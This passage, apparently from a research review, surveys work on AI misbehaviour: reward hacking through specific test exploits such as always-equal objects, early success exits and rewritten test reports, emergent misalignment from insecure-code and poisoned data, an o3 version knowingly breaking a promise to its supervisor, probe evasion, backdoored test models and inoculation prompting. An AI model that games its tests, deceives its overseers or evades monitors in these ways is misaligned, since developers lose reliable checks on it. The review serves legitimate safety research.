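The repair is easy if the developer has kept some harmless prompts. Running them through the new model and resetting the threshold brought the false-positive rate back to its target in all nine comparisons where Shire and Kim report the repair. The developer doesn't need to label new harmful prompts, but still needs harmful examples to check recall. Translating the activations back was less reliable for restoring the false-positive rate. With one method, the rate was still off by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases, even though the AUROC was fine.

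Reinforcement learning can make a probe less accurate, and refitting may only partly fix this. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) followed a model through training on a coding reward. A probe frozen at the start fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while a probe refitted at each stage fell to 0.792, so refitting avoided about half of the loss. The comparison can't show whether the remaining decline occurred because some of the information had disappeared or because it had become harder for a linear probe to read.

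None of these updates targeted the probe. Models can also be trained to keep a behaviour without a probe detecting it, and *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) warns that this can happen when a frozen probe's score is used as the training signal.

### Traces in artificially misaligned models

Researchers rarely have a naturally misaligned model to test a probe on, so they make one, usually by fine-tuning an ordinary model on a narrow set of examples until it has a backdoor, a hidden goal or some other fault. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that this procedure leaves unusually clear marks in the model's activations.

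The researchers studied 33 fine-tuned models, built on seven ordinary ones. Some had been fine-tuned on false facts about subjects such as baking, some to give risky financial or medical advice, and one on lists of numbers that gave it a preference for cats. The researchers ran each model and its original on random web text and took the difference between their activations on the first few tokens. This difference revealed the subject of the fine-tuning, even though the text was unrelated to it. When they steered the cat model along this difference and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about "a cozy cat coffee".

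An AI agent then used these clues to try to work out what each model had been trained on. It identified the broad subject in 91% of cases when allowed five questions to the models, compared with 39% for an agent that had 50 questions but no clues. Broad training of the kind that turns a base model into a chatbot left little or no trace.

The likely cause is overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, the model can do slightly better by always leaning towards cakes. Mixing in an equal amount of unrelated text removed so much of the trace that, on average, the agents no longer identified the subject. In some models, however, the mixture also weakened the belief being implanted.

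This casts doubt on good results from probes on such models and strengthens Anthropic's concern that its probes had detected an artefact of how the researchers inserted the backdoors. In the hidden-goal tests by Hollinsworth and colleagues, a probe might likewise have distinguished the two groups of models partly by detecting the fine-tuning itself.

How much this inflates the scores is unknown. Minder and colleagues did not test deception probes, and their method, unlike a probe, needs a copy of the model from before fine-tuning. Researchers can reduce the risk by mixing unrelated text into the training data for their test models, as Minder and colleagues recommend. They can also compare lies and honest answers from the same fine-tuned model, since a constant trace would appear in both.

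### What a claim of robustness has to specify

Many of the probes in these studies are robust to one kind of pressure but not another, so a developer who calls a probe robust needs to specify who or what applies the pressure. Kumar's probe scored 0.983 on unseen styles, but nobody in that experiment was trying to fool it, so the score is no evidence of how it would perform against a determined user. A probe that stops most hostile users may also become unreliable the next time the developer fine-tunes the model.

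Anyone reporting a probe's miss rate under attack has to state what the attacker could see. The language model that rewrote Google DeepMind's test attacks made one attempt at each request. A user who can see which requests the system blocks, and can try again, should get more of them through, and so should someone who has a copy of the probe. The 42.5% miss rate in that test therefore applies to one attacker with limited information, and a developer shouldn't treat it as the worst case.

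Finally, a claim that a probe holds up needs to specify whether the developer refits it. Jayabahu compared refitted and frozen probes on 14 versions of a system prompt given to one unchanged model. On the rival trials, probes refitted for each version scored between 0.080 and 1.000, while a single frozen probe never scored below 0.875. For one version, the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986, although both had been perfect on the ally trials. Refitted probes did better on the task where the model had to work out the bit, where they reached 1.000 and a frozen probe fell as low as 0.282.

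Refitting a probe therefore does not guarantee a better reading, and the choice of examples matters as much as it did for the original probe. The refitted probe's score also does not measure how well the old probe worked in the days or weeks between the model's update and the refit. The relevant figures for that period are the recall and false-positive rate of the frozen probe at its old threshold.

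## Changing the tasks and rewards that teach misbehaviour

Refitting a probe after each update keeps the monitor working but doesn't change the model's behaviour. The obvious way to reduce reward hacking is to change the tasks and rewards that taught it. Experiments on such changes can also give better evidence about causes than most work on probes, because the researchers alter the incentive themselves and then measure what the model does.

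### How a flawed task teaches cheating

The process usually begins by chance, because a model's attempts at a task vary at random. Suppose the delivery-charge agent copies the expected charges into its program in one attempt out of 1,000. If training consists of 1,000 tasks with 16 attempts at each, the agent will copy them about 16 times without anyone suggesting it.

As in the earlier example, copying always earns the full reward of 1, and honest attempts earn it 30% of the time. A common training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares each attempt's reward with the average for all attempts at the same task. While cheating is rare, that average is about 0.3. An honest attempt scores either 0.7 above the average or 0.3 below it, and these differences average to zero over many attempts. Copying always scores 0.7 above, so the algorithm makes it more likely.

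Repetition then compounds the advantage. In a simplified model of training, each round multiplies the odds of cheating by the same factor:

$$\text{odds}_{n+1} = \text{odds}_n \times e^{\eta\,(R_{\text{cheat}} - R_{\text{honest}})}$$

Here $R$ is the average reward for each kind of attempt, and $\eta$ sets how much the model changes per round. With $\eta$ = 0.1 and rewards of 1 and 0.3, the odds of cheating grow by about 7% a round. Starting from one attempt in 1,000, cheating reaches 3% of attempts after 50 rounds, 52% after 100 and 97% after 150. A developer who checks at round 50 might see little cause for concern, even though the odds grow at the same rate throughout.

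The formula also implies that cheating spreads fastest on tasks the model can hardly ever solve honestly. If honest attempts always passed, the exponent would be zero and copying would gain nothing.

The model may learn something broader than the trick that earned the reward. The delivery task would have given the same reward for copying numbers from one particular file, looking for whatever the tests fail to check, or doing anything the grader scores highly. A habit of looking for gaps in the tests carries over to other tasks, where copying from that file would be useless.

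Models differ in how readily they generalise like this. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* fine-tuned models on 13 types of cheat and tested them on 13 others. When the prompt asked for cheats, GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen 3 32B each found about 35% of the new cheats. When it didn't ask, GPT-OSS still cheated in about 25% of cases and Qwen in fewer than 5%. In reinforcement learning, smaller Qwen 3 models learned to cheat very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for loopholes. A flawed task creates an incentive to cheat, but some models respond to it much more than others.

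### From cheating on tests to wider misbehaviour

In November 2025, Anthropic published a study of how far misbehaviour can spread once a model learns to manipulate its rewards. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, the researchers gave a pretrained model hints about how to manipulate its rewards, then trained it in real programming environments. Because the model received hints, the study can't measure how often a model would find the loopholes unaided.

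*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, which recreated the set-up outside a company's own training system, lists the three loopholes. A program could return an object that counts as equal to anything, so every comparison with the right answer would succeed. It could also exit with a success code before the tests checked anything, or rewrite the test report to show a pass.

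When the model learned to cheat in this way, it also began to use deception and sabotage. This is emergent misalignment, which can also result from fine-tuning on examples of bad behaviour.

Later safety training fixed only part of the problem. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional misalignment* that Anthropic's model remained misaligned in some contexts after reinforcement learning from human feedback, where the reward reflects people's preferences between answers. To test a similar remedy, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code until it became broadly misaligned, then on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. The model then gave almost no misaligned answers to standard questions. The rate was ten times higher, though still only 0.41%, when a system prompt told it to format its answers as Python strings, as in the coding data. The later training had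 removed most of the problem, but a developer who used only the standard questions would have missed the rest.

In Anthropic's study, strict prompts not to cheat made models more likely to sabotage and lie, according to the headline of The Decoder's report. One plausible reason is that a forbidden cheat still earns the reward if it works. Training then rewards the model for disobeying an instruction as well as for passing the tests, and a habit of disobedience can affect much more than programming.

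### Inoculation prompting

In inoculation prompting, the developer asks for or permits the unwanted behaviour in the training prompt, then removes that prompt when the model is in use. If forbidding the cheat teaches the model to disobey, permitting it might avoid teaching that. For example, the delivery-charge agent's training prompt might say that only the visible tests matter and that copying the answers is fine.

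In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested the method in supervised fine-tuning. To inoculate a model against cheating on tests, they changed the prompts to request code that works only on the given test cases. Across four settings, the models learned less of the unwanted behaviour and kept most of the skills the training was meant to teach.

A model can learn less from the same bad answers when the prompt requests them, because training changes a model most when its predictions are wrong. In a simple choice between two answers, the push towards the answer in the training data is proportional to $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gives it. Suppose the agent would copy charges 1% of the time after an ordinary prompt and 90% of the time after a prompt that requests it. Then $1 - p$ is 0.99 with the ordinary prompt and 0.10 with the inoculation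 prompt. Because the inoculation prompt already produces most of the bad behaviour, training changes the weights less. Wichers and colleagues also found that prompts which elicited the behaviour more strongly before training inoculated better, which fits this explanation.

The meaning of the prompt probably matters in reinforcement learning too. An agent that copies charges with permission is following instructions. Dubiński and colleagues report that inoculation substantially reduced emergent misalignment in Anthropic's study, where the model learned from its own attempts and wrote out its reasoning.

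These experiments show that the context in which a model cheats during training affects what it learns from cheating. But the prompt doesn't change the reward, which is still 1 for copying and 0.3 for honest work, so an inoculated agent may keep learning to copy whenever the prompt permits it. Inoculation can limit how far the habit spreads when the developer can't repair the tests.

Behaviour that inoculation suppresses can return when the inoculation prompt is used again. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. Without inoculation, the models gave Hitler's name as their own 31% of the time when a question used the format of those 90 examples. The researchers then trained ten models with the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Seven of the ten gave Hitler's name at most 1%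 of the time without a system prompt. With the inoculation prompt restored, the rate was nearly 100%.

Prompts that only resembled the inoculation prompt could also bring the persona back. In some models, "When roleplaying, be funny!" did so, and so did the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters". A different inoculation prompt worked better, since only prompts very close to it brought the persona back. A developer who has stopped using the inoculation prompt may therefore not know which of a customer's phrases will have the same effect.

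These models learned from answers they had not written, which may exaggerate the problem for reinforcement learning. To get closer to Anthropic's setting, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on false trivia answers it had written. When given the exact inoculation prompt, the model then gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% when another model had written the training answers. Similar and opposite prompts no longer had any effect. Training on a model's own answers also helped with DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B. Including written reasoning in the training data reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

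### Repairing the reward after the model has learned to exploit it

A more direct remedy is to fix the tests. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, examined what this achieves once a model has begun to cheat, and what the model has learned by then. They trained seven open models on programming problems, rewarding them for passing an incomplete set of tests with the same three loopholes as Anthropic's. A complete set of tests, which didn't affect the reward, showed whether each program worked.

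The 14-billion-parameter main model's pass rate on the faulty tests rose to 86%. Its pass rate on the complete tests peaked at 49% near training step 100, then fell to 12%. By the end, about 65% of the model's programs were cheats.

The researchers stopped at many points in training to see what came before the cheating. Each time, they showed the model the same set of finished programs and asked it whether each program solved the problem, whether a limited set of tests would accept it, and whether some specific trick would let it pass without solving the problem. Two other language models scored the answers. The researchers also tracked directions in the activations that corresponded to high scores.

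| What the model could do | Training step, from its activations | Training step, from its answers |
|---|---|---|
| Judge whether a program is correct | 22 | 27 |
| Predict whether the tests will accept it | 43 | 47 |
| Explain how it exploits the tests | 96 | 103 |

Sustained cheating began only around step 164. Beigi and colleagues call the three abilities together PRIME, after the paper's title. A model with all three can recognise that a program is wrong, that it will pass anyway, and why.

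The combined PRIME score, based on the model's answers, predicted cheating before it appeared. Some versions of the model cheated less than 5% of the time but had high scores, and 20 steps later they cheated 37% of the time. Versions that already cheated 15 to 30% of the time but had low scores reached only 25%.

The questions directed the model's attention to weak tests and tricks, so the answers show what it could work out when asked, as an honest code reviewer also could. The sequence does not by itself show a developing plan to cheat. The activation column also relies on hindsight, because the researchers derived the directions from the model at step 200, well after cheating was established. A developer could not have had those directions at step 22 of the same run.

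The study also helps to show when misbehaviour spreads beyond cheating, as Anthropic had found it does. Beigi and colleagues asked each saved version of the model questions unrelated to code. Sustained cheating began about 40 steps after the PRIME score crossed its threshold, and the rate of misaligned answers rose about 45 steps after the crossing, so the two appeared almost together. This correlation comes from one kind of training and doesn't establish that PRIME causes the wider misbehaviour.

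The evidence about the reward is stronger. At about step 180, when 40% of the model's programs were cheats, the researchers copied the model and continued training the copies with different rewards. In the copy rewarded according to the complete tests, cheating dropped to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%. The copies differed only in their reward, so the faulty reward must have been sustaining the cheating.

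The model retained what it had learned about the loopholes, however. Its PRIME score stayed at about 0.73 while it trained on the complete tests. When the researchers brought back the faulty tests after 80 steps, cheating returned to 25% in 22 steps, compared with 164 steps the first time. This may have been faster partly because the remaining 3% of cheats gave the algorithm something to reinforce at once. By contrast, the PRIME score of a copy that received random rewards fell to about 0.15.

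A developer might not want to erase this knowledge, since a programmer who knows how to fool a weak test can write a better one. Beigi and colleagues accept that a model can use PRIME honestly. When they removed the matching directions from the activations, cheating fell by 26 percentage points and coding accuracy barely changed when no tests were involved, but the model also produced fewer partly correct programs and more ordinary failures. They treat this as evidence that PRIME helps cause cheating, and don't recommend the removal as a remedy. The developer therefore has to keep the tests repaired, because a later task with a similar flaw could quickly revive the habit.

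### Constraining how the model represents the task

A developer might do better to stop the model from learning to treat its tasks as tests to beat. *Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* (2026) describes a method intended to do this, called prompt KL regularisation, which adds one term to the training loss. KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another.

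A language model predicts the next token at every position in a text, including positions inside the prompt, where nobody needs the prediction. Prompt KL regularisation compares these unused predictions with those of a reference model, typically a copy from before the training. In a standard notation, the loss becomes

$$L = L_{\text{RL}} + \beta \sum_{t \,\in\, \text{prompt}} \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x_{<t})\big)$$

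$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_v p(v) \log \frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

$L_{\text{RL}}$ is the ordinary loss for reinforcement learning, $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model and $x_{<t}$ is the prompt up to position $t$. The sum in the second line runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the reference model gives each of two possible next words a probability of 0.5, and the model in training gives them 0.9 and 0.1. That position adds 0.37 to the sum, and would add nothing if the two models agreed.

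*Gradient Regularization Prevents Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that most earlier work on reward hacking uses a KL penalty to limit how far training moves the model from a reference model. A penalty on the model's answers also holds back changes the developer wants, such as learning to write better programs, while the prompt-only penalty leaves the answers free to change.

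Across three reward-hacking tasks, prompt KL regularisation kept cheating below 3%, while ordinary training produced rates of up to 100%. The regularised models were also at least as accurate on the real task. This is surprising because the reward and the environment were unchanged, so successful cheating would still have been rewarded. In the simplified model of training, rewarded cheating should eventually become the dominant behaviour.

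The explanation may be that learning to cheat depends on a change in how the model represents the task before it starts to answer. Swapping the activations over the prompt between models could transfer cheating from one model to another or reduce it. Steering the activations over the prompt also gave better combinations of low cheating and high accuracy than steering them over the answer. Because both experiments changed the activations directly, they are evidence that the model's representation of the prompt plays a causal role in cheating.

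The result comes from only three tasks and may not hold through long training on thousands of varied ones. The penalty also keeps the model's representation of the task close to the reference model's. If the reference model already looks for loopholes, the penalty would presumably preserve that tendency.

### Loopholes nobody has found

To repair a reward, developers need to know what is wrong with it. When Beigi and colleagues closed two of their three loopholes, the model switched to the third. Sixty steps later, between 49% and 61% of its programs exploited the remaining loophole, depending on which one the researchers had left open. A developer who knew about only the two closed loopholes would have seen cheats that used them largely disappear, while the model produced as many bad programs as before.

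The problem is worse where no program can check the answer. For medical or scientific questions, developers may have a language model grade each answer against a rubric, a list of points that a good answer should cover. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* found that models learned to exploit weak graders, for example by meeting only part of a multi-part requirement. Stronger graders substantially reduced this but didn't eliminate it. They also didn't prevent reward hacking when the rubric left out an important kind of failure, because a grader that applies an incomplete rubric correctly can still reward a bad answer.

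Developers can also penalise any cheating that a detector catches, but this makes the detector part of the reward. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* compares this remedy with others.

### Good behaviour aimed at the grader

Even a reward with no loopholes doesn't show why a model behaves well. An agent that aims to produce correct bills for the customer and an agent that aims for a high score will write the same program if the grader rewards only correct programs. They may behave differently when the grader makes a mistake or is absent. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls the second agent's tendency reward-seeking, and defines it as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards.

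The researchers, from OpenAI and Apollo Research, measured this by changing the belief. They fine-tuned each of two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and OpenAI leaders who insist on honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. The documents never showed a model acting on the preferences, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate.

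The opposing preferences are important to the design because they force the model to side with either the grader or its developers. If the documents had covered only the grader's preferences, a well-meaning model might have inferred that its developers wanted the same thing.

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3, saved during a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In the test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a file-editing tool that it needed to complete a programming task.

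| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards completing the task | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The belief made a difference of 16 percentage points in the early version and 78 in the late one. In a transcript the researchers picked as an example, the late version called its plan "explicit deception: a broken promise with the supervisor" and went ahead. A second test, which pressured the model to falsify regulatory reports, produced a similar pattern.

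The last column of the table shows that the late version broke fewer promises than the early one when the model believed that the grader rewarded honesty. A developer who relied on behavioural tests under that condition alone would wrongly conclude that training had made the model more honest.

The researchers also used harmless preferences about coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding tests and four saved versions of o3, the model became more likely during training to side with the grader against users, OpenAI's leaders or a fictional EU law. Its preferences changed much less when the documents set two of the other authorities against each other, so training had not simply made it more responsive to any authority it read about.

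In the experiment, two copies of the same model behaved differently after learning opposite beliefs, which is good evidence that the belief affected the behaviour. The evidence that reinforcement learning increased reward-seeking is weaker, because it comes from one training run, with no comparison run that used a different reward.

A more direct comparison comes from two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on programming tasks until they learned to edit the test files. In a test of coding style, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 in the version that had learned to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 to 15 points. The documents never mentioned the cheats, so the training seems to have taught both models something broader than how to edit a test file, though to very different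 degrees.

The measurement has weaknesses. Fine-tuning on the documents may change more than the intended belief. In the early version of o3, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its original level, perhaps because they made honesty more prominent. Højmark and colleagues didn't compare the models broadly on unrelated tasks before and after fine-tuning. They also had to adjust the method extensively to get reliable results, so a small difference in a new model might mean only that the documents hadn't instilled the intended belief.

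Reward-seeking is hard to train away because a model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward gets the same reward as one that shares the developer's aims. Further training against bad behaviour may only teach the model more about what the grader rewards. Activations could help to distinguish the two kinds of model. Højmark and colleagues cite an activation monitor that Anthropic used on Claude Opus 4.8. The monitor found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, steering against the model's representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward. However, awareness alone is weak evidence of reward-seeking, because a model can recognise that its work will be graded and still do what the user wants.

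## Changing the data a model learns from

A model also learns from unscored text during pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, so a developer can change its behaviour by adding, removing or correcting examples. Researchers have tested this by fine-tuning models on a few thousand examples and by training models from scratch on hundreds of billions of tokens.

### What insecure code teaches a model

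In 2025, Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in models they had fine-tuned to write insecure code. Their dataset contained 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each followed by an answer with a security flaw. The users hadn't asked for the flaw, and the assistant never mentioned it. Dubiński and colleagues recount that models fine-tuned on this data praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code.

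Betley and colleagues also built two control datasets.

| Dataset | What the user asks for | What the assistant writes | Misalignment on ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure | Help with a coding task | Insecure code, with no warning | Broad |
| Secure | Help with the same tasks | Secure code | Almost none |
| Educational | Insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a class | The same insecure code | Almost none |

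The models started out the same, so differences in their later behaviour must come from the data. The secure dataset shows that neither the coding requests nor fine-tuning in general caused the misalignment. The educational dataset shows that the insecure code alone did not cause it either, because its answers are identical to those in the insecure dataset. The same answers imply an assistant that secretly harms the user in the insecure dataset, but one that does what the user asks in the educational dataset. Betley and colleagues therefore attributed the misalignment to the malicious intent that the data implied.

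That explanation needs qualifying, because the educational dataset can still cause misalignment on some prompts. When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on it, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 7.1% of its answers were misaligned when the question was framed as material for a class. Models trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers with either wording. Stating a legitimate purpose in the training data seems to have confined most of the misalignment to similar prompts, as inoculation prompting can. The effect was much weaker in GPT-4o, where 0.3% of answers to the class-framed questions were misaligned.

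In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) repeated the comparison in eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance. For each field they generated 6,000 questions, each with a correct answer, an obviously wrong answer and a subtly wrong answer. Training GPT-4o on either kind of wrong answer made it broadly misaligned, while training it on correct answers did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones, and a person checking the data is more likely to miss them.

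Reinforcement learning had the same effect when the grader rewarded wrong answers, although these models had no malicious text to imitate. Wang and colleagues take the result as a sign that training brings out a character the model learned in pretraining. Some of the models mentioned a "bad boy persona" in their chain of thought.

Owain Evans, whose team discovered emergent misalignment, gave a similar explanation in an interview with Qureshi (2026). He said that pretraining text contains few characters who are kind and honest about everything except Python. Generally malicious characters are much more common there, so training can fit the bad code more easily by making the model malicious in general. Evans added that nobody yet has a full explanation.

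### A marker that is also a cause

Wang and colleagues looked for this character in GPT-4o's activations. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on activations from the model's middle layer. They then ran the model on the same 44 questions before and after fine-tuning it on bad data. They ranked the features by how much their activity rose and steered the model with each of the top 1,000.

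The feature with the strongest effect was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so the researchers named it the "toxic persona". Its activity rose more in every misaligned model they examined than in any aligned one. That makes it a good marker of misalignment, but the difference alone doesn't show that the feature causes misalignment, because a by-product could also separate the two groups.

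Steering experiments give good reason to think that the feature is part of how the bad data caused the misbehaviour. Pushing the original GPT-4o along the feature's direction made it give misaligned answers, although it had not been trained on the bad data. Pushing the fine-tuned models in the opposite direction suppressed their misalignment, so they seem to have depended on the feature. Without this second result, steering might have produced misalignment by a route that fine-tuning doesn't use. The researchers also limited the strength of each push so that at most 10% of answers became incoherent, which makes it unlikely that steering had simply broken the models.

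The toxic persona is not the only feature that contributes to emergent misalignment. Several features related to sarcasm had similar effects, and OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that other features become less active in misaligned models. Reactivating some of these restored good behaviour. A probe that read only the toxic persona would therefore cover only one of several pathways. Fleming and DeMets gave this as one of the reasons a biomarker can fail as a surrogate endpoint.

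The toxic persona feature contributes to the misbehaviour, but it became more active because the developer trained the model on bad answers. Steering against the feature does not undo the changes that this training made to the weights, so the developer would have to keep steering whenever the model runs.

Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and fine-tuned it on only about 120 examples of secure code, which reduced misaligned answers to 0.1%. A similar amount of correct health advice reduced them to 0.5%, though this model still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code. Almost any good data may therefore suppress the broad misalignment, but removing the original behaviour requires examples that correct it directly.

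The repair was probably less complete than these figures suggest. On a wider set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour were still above their original level after further training. Dubiński and colleagues used 10,000 corrective examples, and some misalignment remained there too.

### Bad data that ordinary checks miss

Developers rarely train a model entirely on bad examples, so it matters how much bad data it takes to cause misalignment. Wang and colleagues varied the share of bad data while keeping the dataset the same size. Misalignment appeared once about 25% of the health advice was subtly wrong, or about 75% of the code was insecure. The toxic persona feature was already substantially more active when only 5% of the data was bad.

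Those thresholds depend on what the testers ask. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations, then asked it the standard questions. Even with 90% insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of its answers were misaligned. When they used the system prompt to ask for Python strings, the rate was 25.0%, and it was 22.3% for a model trained on only 20% insecure code. The early rise in the toxic persona feature may have reflected misalignment of this kind that the test questions did not reveal, though the two studies used different mixtures.

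In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes containing a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But when a user said they were bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none when the user was bored on a road trip. Adding good data had limited the misalignment to topics connected with the sea, which few safety tests would cover.

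Diluting bad examples is therefore a poor substitute for removing them, but a developer can only remove examples that someone can recognise as bad. The 90 answers that led GPT-4.1 to adopt Hitler's identity were about things like his favourite composer, and Evans pointed out to Qureshi that each would pass a check on its own. To work out that they described Hitler, the model had to combine them with what it had learned in pretraining.

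Evans also described an experiment on what his team calls subliminal learning. A model that had learned to prefer owls generated sequences of numbers, and the researchers removed anything associated with owls. A second model trained on the numbers still came to prefer owls. The effect was strongest when both models descended from the same base model. Developers often train cheaper models on the output of larger ones, so they may pass on a trait that nobody can find by reading the data. In that case, the useful intervention is to choose or repair the model that generates the data.

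### Changing how AI systems are portrayed

Pretraining text contains many stories and articles about AI systems that deceive people or seize power, and a model might learn from them how an AI is supposed to behave. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens.

The researchers trained four versions of a language model. The first learned from ordinary web text, and the second from the same text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two learned from ordinary text plus invented documents in which an AI faced a high-stakes choice, and behaved badly in one version's documents and well in the other's. These documents made up about 1% of the training text. The researchers then gave each model thousands of questions, each describing a short scenario with two possible actions,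 and counted how often it chose the misaligned one. They had based the invented documents on one set of these questions, drawn from articles, and held back another set, drawn from textbooks.

| Pretraining data | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
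| Stories of aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones, and the benefit extended to the textbook questions. It also remained after all the models went through the same fine-tuning. With a system prompt to be helpful, harmless and honest, the fine-tuned model that had been trained on text about well-behaved AI chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary text.

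These models were small, and choosing between two described actions is very different from doing a task. A model might also learn how well-behaved AIs answer such questions without acquiring a motive that governs its behaviour elsewhere. Tice and colleagues found that the added documents did not protect against emergent misalignment.

In March 2026, OpenAI tried the method on a stronger model, about the size of o4-mini, and got much weaker results. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes training the model on 340 million tokens of the same invented documents, between pretraining and reinforcement learning. Good and bad stories still led to different behaviour on Tice and colleagues' questions, but the difference was smaller. In more realistic conversations, the two kinds of story led to similar behaviour, and neither made it worse than training without stories. On agentic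 tests, which included coding problems that a model could pass only by cheating, models trained on good stories, bad stories or no stories scored about the same on average.

OpenAI suggests that stories of either kind may simply make the subject of alignment more prominent to the model. It also acknowledges that using more documents, or introducing them earlier, might work better. But Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit with 500 million synthetic tokens in the last 1% of training before fine-tuning. The small quantity of documents is therefore unlikely to fully explain the difference in results, which may owe more to OpenAI's reinforcement learning and harder tests.

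Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, showed that a small amount of later data can override this kind of training. They invented a world in which an AI dispatcher assigns crews to trading voyages, either by following a charter of fair rules or by choosing the cheapest crew. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of text about dispatchers who follow the charter. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 assignments in which following the charter and choosing the cheapest crew led to the same choice.

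After fine-tuning, the model followed the charter 90% of the time when the charter's choice was not the cheapest crew. The researchers repeated the fine-tuning with 164 of the assignments (2%) replaced by ones in which the cheapest crew was chosen over the charter's choice. This model followed the charter 13% of the time. In conversation, it still endorsed the charter about as often as before, so a developer who only asked about its values would have missed the change.

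The task is artificial and most of the results come from single training runs, but the work is still relevant to the delivery-charge agent. A developer might fill the agent's early training with documents about honest programmers, then spoil the effect with a small number of tasks that reward copied answers.

Training on documents works better when the later training teaches the same behaviour. Anthropic trained models on 41 million tokens of documents about its specification for model behaviour, then fine-tuned them on examples of aligned behaviour. This reduced misalignment in agentic tests more than fine-tuning alone, whether the models were fine-tuned on 1,250 examples, 80,000, or numbers in between. Baines and colleagues found that their documents helped models follow rules that the fine-tuning examples never demonstrated, though unreliably. GLM-4.5-Air followed such rules 53% of the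 time, up from 19%.

### Removing dangerous knowledge

Filtering can also limit what a model knows, which may be easier than shaping what it tends to do. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to produce models that lacked knowledge relevant to biological weapons. They focused on open-weight models, which anyone can download and fine-tune.

Their filter flags any document that contains at least two terms from a list of technical terms. A small classifier can then check the flagged documents and return the harmless ones to the dataset. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, or 8.42% of the pretraining documents. Even with the classifier, filtering used less than 1% as much computation as training the model.

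Researchers trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on the filtered and unfiltered data and compared them on a benchmark of harmless questions used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46% on the full benchmark, so they excluded questions that other models could guess without knowing any biology. When models had to judge each answer without seeing the others, those trained on filtered data did no better than chance. Filtering didn't lower scores on unrelated subjects.

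The researchers then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of text about the relevant biology over 10,000 steps. The filtered models substantially resisted the attack throughout, whereas a few hundred steps or fewer had usually been enough to undo earlier safeguards. One such safeguard, circuit breaking, trains a finished model to scramble its activations on harmful text. Even fine-tuning on harmless text quickly undid circuit breaking, but it did not give the filtered models the knowledge they lacked.

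Filtering did much less when the attacker supplied the knowledge. The filtered models could answer questions about a paper well when its abstract was in the prompt. Adding circuit breaking largely prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and put the answer in the prompt. An agent with a search tool could find such material itself, although O'Brien and colleagues note that a person could use the same search tool without the model.

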